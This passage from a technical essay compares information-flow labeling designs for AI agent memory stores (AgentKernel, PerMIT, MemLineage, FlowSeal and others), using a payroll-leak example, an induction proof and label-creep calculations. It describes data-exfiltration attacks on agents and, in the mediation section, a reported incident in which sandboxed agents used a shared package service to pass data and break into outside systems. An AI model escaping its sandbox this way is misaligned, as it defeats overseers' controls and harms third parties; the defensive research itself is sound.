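The method depends on its first step, segmentation. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a segmentation error can give an entry a weaker label than it should have, and that using a single label for the whole session avoids this risk. They are mainly concerned with attackers who deliberately make trusted and untrusted text hard to tell apart.

It can go wrong without an attacker, though. Suppose the manager replies to an email about box prices and adds the payroll total underneath. If the software treats the whole message as part of the price list, an entry containing the total becomes public. A similar mistake with integrity labels could make the agent trust a stranger's advice.

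Zou and colleagues argue that a second layer would limit the damage. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool may use and has the operating system block everything else. This would help if a tool tried to contact an unexpected server, but it wouldn't stop the payroll total from going out in an ordinary email, because the email tool is supposed to contact the mail server.

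The AgentKernel paper reports no experiments on its memory labels, and nobody else appears to have tested them yet. It describes measurements of speed and security as pending. It also leaves open whether the search for labels would be fast enough with millions of entries, and how well the segmentation would resist deliberate attacks. Its security claims have no machine-checked proof. AgentKernel's entry labels are an interesting proposal, but the evidence for them is much weaker than the evidence for MemLineage's.

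The two designs also protect labels differently. AgentKernel signs the agent's identity and the record of its actions, and links each memory to the agent that wrote it. The paper doesn't describe a separate signature on each memory's label. To protect the labels, the design relies on the agent having no way to reach the store except through AgentKernel.

### PerMIT: a new block instead of a new label

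Both designs label an entry when the agent saves it, but the entry's status can change later, for instance when a user checks a summary and approves it. PerMIT, which lets people approve untrusted data, stores each approval as a separate record and doesn't change the block's label. In PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues assume that labels come from the data's source and that stored blocks never change. If a model summarizes untrusted memories, the summary goes into memory as a new untrusted block.

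HiStar also keeps an object's label fixed, to stop programs from signalling through label changes. Because PerMIT's blocks don't change, the text someone approved also can't be replaced with different text under the same approval.

On these assumptions, and provided the approval screen shows values faithfully, Jiang and colleagues prove two integrity theorems. The first is that every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what someone approved for that tool. The second is that if the user's typed input, the approval screens and the approval decisions are the same in two runs, the agent behaves the same way in both, even if the untrusted memories differ. The proof checker Lean 4 has verified both theorems for a memory with a single user.

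These theorems are about trust, but a system that satisfies them would also protect some secrets. PerMIT treats everything from files and tools as untrusted, including the payroll file, so the agent gets only a reference to the payroll total. If email counts as a sensitive tool, someone has to approve the exact figure before the agent can send it, and the manager might well notice the problem then. If the manager had typed the total into the chat, however, PerMIT would count it as trusted, and the agent could email it without approval.

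PerMIT can also share memories among many users. Once enough of them have approved an entry for a particular tool, new users no longer have to. That makes sense for integrity, since many independent checks are better than one, but not for secrecy, because a hundred people in payroll can confirm that a figure is correct without making it any less confidential.

The rule against relabeling in place would also suit sensitivity labels, but as on HiStar, someone who finds a label that is too weak has to delete the old copy. In a memory that a model keeps rewriting, they would also have to delete every later summary that drew on it. They could find those summaries through MemLineage's list of parents, as long as the software recorded each summary's parents correctly when saving it.

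## How the systems compare, and what an agent store would need

Saving a label with the payroll note isn't enough. The system also has to apply the label when an agent writes the note and when another agent reads it, and the systems differ most on these two steps. (The tables leave out AgentKernel, because nobody appears to have tested its memory labels.)

| System | What carries the label | At a write | After a restart | At a read |
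|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiStar | every kernel object | the object's label must cover the writer's | files and running programs return with their labels | the thread must first raise its own label |
| Flume | processes and files | the file's label must cover the process's | file labels return | the process must first add the file's tags |
| SELinux | processes and files | a policy rule or the folder sets the label | file labels return | the reader's label stays the same |
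| TaintDroid | variables, messages and whole files | the file's label grows | file labels return | the data gets the whole file's label |
| SimpleFlow | processes and files, one bit each | the kernel marks the file | file marks return | the kernel marks the process |
| AOHP | a placeholder in the text | the agent saves the placeholder | the placeholder is still in the text | the agent sees only the placeholder |
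| IFDB | rows and processes | the row gets the process's label | row labels return | the query leaves out rows the process may not read |
| FIDES | messages and variables | no label goes into the store unless the developer adds one | labels are gone | the data gets the reading tool's label |
| NeuroTaint | memory entries | the label goes into the entry's metadata | labels return | the label returns, without an alarm |
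| SPA | stored values | the value gets the join of its inputs' labels | not tested | the result gets the stored label |
| MemLineage | memory entries | the entry gets a trust level from its parents | signed labels return | the software checks the signature |

| System | Who may remove a tag | What users have to trust | Tuesday's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiStar | the tag's owners | the kernel and the owners' programs | blocked |
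| Flume | holders of the right to remove it | Flume, all of Linux and the declassifying programs | blocked |
| SELinux | programs that the policy lets relabel files | Linux and the policy | sent, unless payroll work has its own process type |
| TaintDroid | nobody, since it only reports leaks | the modified Android | sent, probably without a report if the model runs on an outside server |
| SimpleFlow | administrators and trusted programs | Linux, the trusted programs and the firewall | marked, for the firewall to block |
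| AOHP | a trusted program that checks the policy | that program, the vault and the rules that recognise private data | needs approval, if AOHP recognised the figures |
| IFDB | processes and views with the right to | the database and the extended PHP or Python | blocked, if the agent's software tracks labels |
| FIDES | whoever writes the policy | the planner and the labels on tools | sent, unless the developer labels the tool that opens notes |
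| NeuroTaint | anyone who can edit the metadata | the metadata and the text comparisons | sent, then probably reported |
| SPA | nobody | the checker and the tool policies | blocked, if the note is in SPA's own store |
| MemLineage | nobody, though a user can approve a call | the signing keys and the record of parents | sent, because the labels cover trust and not secrecy |

HiStar, Flume, IFDB and SPA can block the email because they save the label with the data, apply it when someone reads the data back, and check it before anything leaves the system.

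Ouyang and Hou suggest running FIDES on top of MemLineage. MemLineage would keep the labels between sessions, and FIDES would check them while the agent plans. For the payroll note, though, MemLineage would first need sensitivity tags as well as trust levels.

### Five conditions

Krohn and colleagues list four guarantees for Bob's text editor on Flume: a program that reads his secret files gets his tag, can write only to files and programs that also have the tag, can't remove it, and can't use the network. They say a simple inductive argument shows from these that the editor can't leak Bob's data.

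An agent store needs a similar list. The first two conditions are the updates that *Tether* makes, and the third keeps the labels between sessions:

- **Writing:** when w writes to a stored item o, label(o) becomes label(o) ⊔ label(w)
- **Reading:** when r reads o, label(r) becomes label(r) ⊔ label(o)
- **Saving:** the store saves each item and its label in one step, and restores them together
- **Mediation:** data can't move by any route that avoids the monitor
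- **Removal:** only someone entitled to remove a tag can remove it

A store with fixed labels, like HiStar's, meets the writing condition by refusing any write to an item whose label is too weak for the data. Someone also has to label the original secret correctly, since none of the five conditions covers that.

The event-order rule then needs only a new trigger. Instead of "after reading the payroll file, send nothing outside", it becomes "after reading anything tagged payroll, send nothing outside":

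G(read(o) and payroll ∈ label(o) → G ¬send_external)

The monitor still needs only one bit per session for this rule, and the bit can still reset to 0 each morning.

### Why the rule now catches every copy

A stored item or an agent's context is "exposed" if payroll data may have reached it. The claim is that everything exposed has the payroll tag after any number of events.

At the start, only the payroll file is exposed, and it has the tag. Now suppose the claim is true after n events. The next event must be one of these:

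1. **An agent writes an item.** If the agent's context is exposed, it has the tag, and the writing condition adds the tag to the item. If the item was already exposed, the join keeps its tag.
2. **An agent reads an item.** If the item is exposed, it has the tag, and the reading condition adds the tag to the agent's context.
3. **A session ends or the machine restarts.** Contexts disappear. Stored items come back with their tags because of the saving condition. A new session starts with an empty context, which isn't exposed.
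4. **Someone removes the tag from an item.** The removal condition means that this person was entitled to release it, so the item no longer counts as exposed.
5. **Anything else happens.** Because of the mediation condition, no data moves, so nothing new becomes exposed.

In every case the claim is still true after n + 1 events, so by induction it is always true. If Tuesday's agent opens any exposed copy, after any number of sessions, copies or rewrites, the copy has the tag, the bit changes to 1, and the monitor blocks the email.

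A message from one agent to another counts as a write by the sender and a read by the recipient. The same rule applies when a program passes text to a new session. Programs that summarize, copy or index notes also count as agents.

The claim is only that everything exposed has the tag. An item with the tag may contain no payroll data, like the note about the coffee machine. The proof also does not cover covert channels such as timing. Labels that rise automatically, as they do here, create one such channel, so a store that has to resist hostile agents should make them request a higher label, as HiStar and Flume do.

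### One failure for each missing condition

| Missing condition | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Writing | An agent on SELinux reads the payroll file and saves a note, which gets the notes folder's ordinary label. |
| Reading | A database lets an agent read a row tagged payroll but doesn't change the agent's label, so the agent can email the row. |
| Saving | The store writes the note to disk, and the power fails before it writes the label. |
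| Mediation | An administrator's script copies Flume's files straight from the disk to a web server. |
| Removal | An agent deletes the label from its own note, because the label is in an attribute that it can edit. |

A power failure can leave a note saved without its label. This risk is easy to overlook, because many programs would keep notes in one database and labels in another. HiStar avoids it with write-ahead logging, which makes each group of changes take effect completely or not at all, as Zeldovich and colleagues explain. A store without such a log could save the label first and refuse to open any item that lacks one.

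Mediation is probably the hardest condition to meet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a recent failure at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, agents ran in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them, but shared a service for downloading software packages. The agents used this service to pass data between runs and had it make internet requests for them. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The restrictions covered the agents' own connections but not those of the package service, which the agents could control.

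A system that restricts the removal of labels also needs a practical procedure for removing them, or people will look for ways around them. In Flume, someone with the necessary rights can create a filter, which replaces one set of tags with another when a program opens a file. If old budget notes had their own tag, the payroll department could release them all with one filter, without changing the labels on disk. But the filter would also release any note given that tag later.

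### Shell commands that write files

A tool called `save_note` has one obvious output, so a monitor can easily label it. Many agents can also run shell commands, such as:

`cat payroll.csv | python3 budget.py > note.txt`

Here `cat` reads the payroll file and pipes it to a Python script, `budget.py`, and the shell saves the result as a note. A monitor could find the names of the payroll file and the note in the command, but `budget.py` may open other files that the command doesn't mention.

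The operating system can track what processes actually read and write. On SimpleFlow, the kernel marks the `cat` process when `cat` reads the confidential file. As Petullo explains, the kernel also marks a process that reads from a marked process, so the mark passes through the pipe to Python and then to the note. *Tether* gets similar information by tracing which files each command reads and writes.

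Without such tracking, the safe assumption is that a command reads and writes everything it can reach. One payroll session could then put the payroll tag on an entire working folder. A developer can limit this by giving each command access only to the files it needs.

Commands can also schedule work for later. If an agent writes a script on Monday and schedules it for Tuesday morning, the script can run without an agent opening it. The system therefore has to treat running a file as reading it, so that the new process gets the script's label.

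### Search that doesn't reveal hidden notes

Many agents search their notes with a vector index. The index stores an embedding for each note, which is a list of numbers that represents the note's meaning, and finds the embeddings closest to the question's. An embedding is calculated from the note, so under the writing condition the embedding gets the note's label. If the program splits a long note into pieces and indexes each one, every piece also gets the whole note's label.

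An index of all the notes has a label that is the join of their labels, which is the problem that disabled the search index in Flume's wiki. The store can either let only a trusted search program read the index or build a separate index for each combination of tags. Ten tags have 1,024 possible combinations, but the store needs indexes only for the combinations it uses.

Before it ranks notes, a trusted search program should remove the ones the agent may not read. Suppose an agent that may read only unlabeled notes asks for the five notes closest to "merger plans", and the three closest are secret. If the program ranks first and filters afterwards, the agent gets two notes instead of five and can infer that three hidden notes are about mergers. If it filters first, the agent gets the five closest notes it may read, as if the secret notes didn't exist.

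Search scores can also reveal hidden notes. Some search methods give more weight to words that are rare in the store, so a score for "merger" can depend on how many secret notes contain that word. The program should calculate word rarity only from notes the agent may read. Filtering the notes before searching can be slower, because an index built for all of them may work less well for a small subset.

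The filter needs a limit for each session, like a thread's clearance on HiStar. A session that answers suppliers could have the limit {}. That session would never retrieve the payroll note, so it couldn't leak the figures, but it also couldn't find the packaging budget, even if someone had a legitimate reason to ask.

### Caches, backups and shared memory

A cache keeps recent results so that a program doesn't have to produce them again. Suppose Monday's agent asks a model for the packaging budget, and the program caches the reply under the wording of the question. If someone asks the same question on Tuesday, the program can return the reply without opening the note. The cached reply therefore needs the label of the context that produced it, and using the reply has to count as a read. The program should also keep separate caches for sessions with different limits, because otherwise an agent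 can infer from an unusually fast answer that someone else has already asked about the merger.

Backups need more than a tool that copies labels. On Flume, for example, a backup must also include the tag registry, because a file with a long label may store only a short identifier that has to be looked up there. Restoring an old backup can also undo corrections. If someone found an unlabeled payroll note in March and replaced it with a labeled one, restoring February's backup would bring the unlabeled note back.

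Even correctly labeled copies carry a risk. Zeldovich and colleagues point out that someone who gains ownership of a tag can read surviving copies of files that should have been deleted. For example, a new payroll manager might be able to read notes in an old backup that the company meant to destroy.

If several agents share a memory, they can also interfere with each other between two steps:

1. Agent A checks a note's label, which is {}.
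2. Agent B adds the payroll total, and the label becomes {payroll}.
3. Agent A reads the text and treats it as {}.

Flume had a similar problem when several machines shared one file system, because another machine could change a file between the label check and the operation that followed. Flume therefore works on a file it has already opened instead of looking up the name again. An agent store can avoid the problem by never changing an entry. Agent B would create a new entry labeled {payroll}, and Agent A would still have the old text with the old label.

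### Labeling notes that already exist

Most companies would add labels to a store already full of notes. On SELinux, as Morris describes, installation tools can label files as they install them, and administrators can set labels by hand. That works when someone knows what each file is for. Old agent notes are harder to label, because people may not remember which sessions produced them.

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, describe FlowSeal, a design from September 2026 that starts from the secrets instead of the notes:

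1. The owner registers each private record with its text, category, owner and permitted recipients. Software can take some of these details from email senders or document permissions.
2. When the agent reads something through a tool, a program called the interceptor searches the result for registered records and notes which ones it finds.
3. If the agent writes a summary of several records, FlowSeal registers the summary as a new record. The agent may share it only with people who may receive all of the originals.
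4. Before the agent sends or shares anything, the interceptor checks the recipient. It always allows trusted recipients and always blocks those on a blacklist.
5. For anyone else, a second language model compares the message with the private records and answers "safe" or "blocked".

If the payroll department registered its monthly total of 412,000, FlowSeal could recognise the figure in an old note that has no label. It would have more trouble recognising a note containing only "packaging can go up to 9,000", because that text doesn't appear in the payroll record. Shim and colleagues say that rewording is the main reason the second model misses leaks.

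Their experiments used 105 scenarios in which an outsider tries to get private information from an agent. In one attack, the outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so that the request looks like ordinary teamwork. Shim and colleagues also removed parts of FlowSeal to see what each contributed:

| Version | Private items leaked in this attack | Harmless tasks completed |
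|---|---|---|
| A prompt that tells the agent to check for consent | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without its instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Second model always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Second model always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |

The last row shows a risk for any labeled store. FlowSeal counts all the private records as read from the start, and every recipient in these tests was unknown. If the second model always answered "blocked", the agent couldn't complete any harmless tasks.

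FlowSeal also holds back information that it should share. In a test where the owner agreed to each request for permission, agents using FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the private items, compared with 61–86% for four other defenses. This was mainly because the FlowSeal agents asked for permission less often.

None of this directly tests the case where an agent saves a secret in one session and reads it in another. Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal with real Gmail and Notion accounts, where it reduced leaks from 34.7% to 0% in one kind of attack. But they counted a leak only if a private fact appeared word for word, so the test could not reveal the weakness with reworded facts. They also didn't compare FlowSeal with FIDES. In FIDES the planner program checks the labels, although they argue that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model.

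Scanning will probably miss some notes. Suppose it finds nine of the ten sensitive notes in a store of 200. A session that reads ten random notes has a 5% chance of opening the missed one. Over 60 such sessions, the chance that at least one opens it is about 95%.

It would be safer to give every old note a temporary tag, such as "unreviewed", and let a person or a scan remove the tag. A session that read an unreviewed note couldn't send anything outside. This would be inconvenient at first, but reviewers could start with the notes that agents use most.

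### How quickly labels spread

If 5% of the entries in a store are labeled and each session retrieves ten entries independently, about 60% of sessions (0.95¹⁰) retrieve no labeled entries. The other 40% become restricted, and everything they write gets the label too. About 40% of new entries are therefore labeled, compared with 5% of the old ones.

If s is the labeled share of the store, the labeled share of new entries is

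1 − (1 − s)¹⁰

This is greater than s whenever s is between 0 and 1, so the labeled share keeps growing. Imagine a store with 200 notes, 10 of them labeled, to which agents add 20 notes a week. If every session writes the same number of notes, the averages are roughly:

| Weeks | Labeled share of the store | Sessions that become restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 40% |
| 1 | 8% | 57% |
| 2 | 12% | 73% |
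| 4 | 22% | 91% |
| 10 | 44% | more than 99% |

This can happen without anyone opening the payroll file again. Real searches aren't random, so labels would spread faster among notes on related topics and more slowly between unrelated ones.

Finer labels would help if a restricted session could leave some of its new entries unlabeled. Let r be the share of its entries that get the label. The labeled share of new entries is then

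r × (1 − (1 − s)¹⁰)

which is at most 10 × r × s. If r is below 10%, new entries are less often labeled than old ones, and the labeled share of the store falls. If r is 20%, the share rises until it reaches about 17%, when 84% of sessions still retrieve at least one labeled entry. In general, if sessions retrieve k entries, finer labels stop the spread only if r is no more than 1/k.

### Whether finer labels can be safe

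Researchers disagree more about where to solve the problem than about the problem itself. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) say that, for now, a system can only assume that a model's output has every label on its inputs. They use "label explosion" for the extreme form of label creep, in which every piece of data has every label. They still recommend information-flow control as an extra layer.

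*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which has many of the same authors, suggests three ways to make labels more precise.

One option is to replace a yes-or-no tag with an estimate of how much information the output contains about each source. For secrets, this has the same weakness as MemLineage's weights, because text with a low estimate could still contain the exact payroll total.

Another way to test whether an input influenced an agent is to remove or change it and see whether the agent acts differently. This can fail if two notes contain the same figure, because removing either one alone changes nothing, so each seems to have had no influence. Testing every combination of ten notes would take 1,023 extra runs. For secrecy, removing all the notes with a given tag at once would be simpler, taking one extra run per tag.

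The most ambitious idea is to trace information through the model's internal calculations, which would require an accurate simplified account of how the model works. The paper presents this idea as a research direction, not an existing tool.

Shim and colleagues also mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that labels outputs according to which inputs influenced them, but they say it calculates labels without enforcing them. FlowSeal itself keeps broad labels and relies on the second model to check whether a message contains a secret when it is being sent. NeuroTaint also waits until the agent uses a sink.

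Waiting until then lets the agent do more of its work, but replaces a fixed rule with a judgment that can be wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues object that if a probabilistic check is right 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same error rate might be acceptable to a company that worries only about rare accidents.

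Limiting which sessions can read labeled data can slow label creep without finer labels. Suppose only one session in ten may retrieve labeled notes or open the original secrets. If all sessions write equally often, at most about 10% of new entries can get a label. The other nine sessions can still send email, but have to work without the labeled notes.
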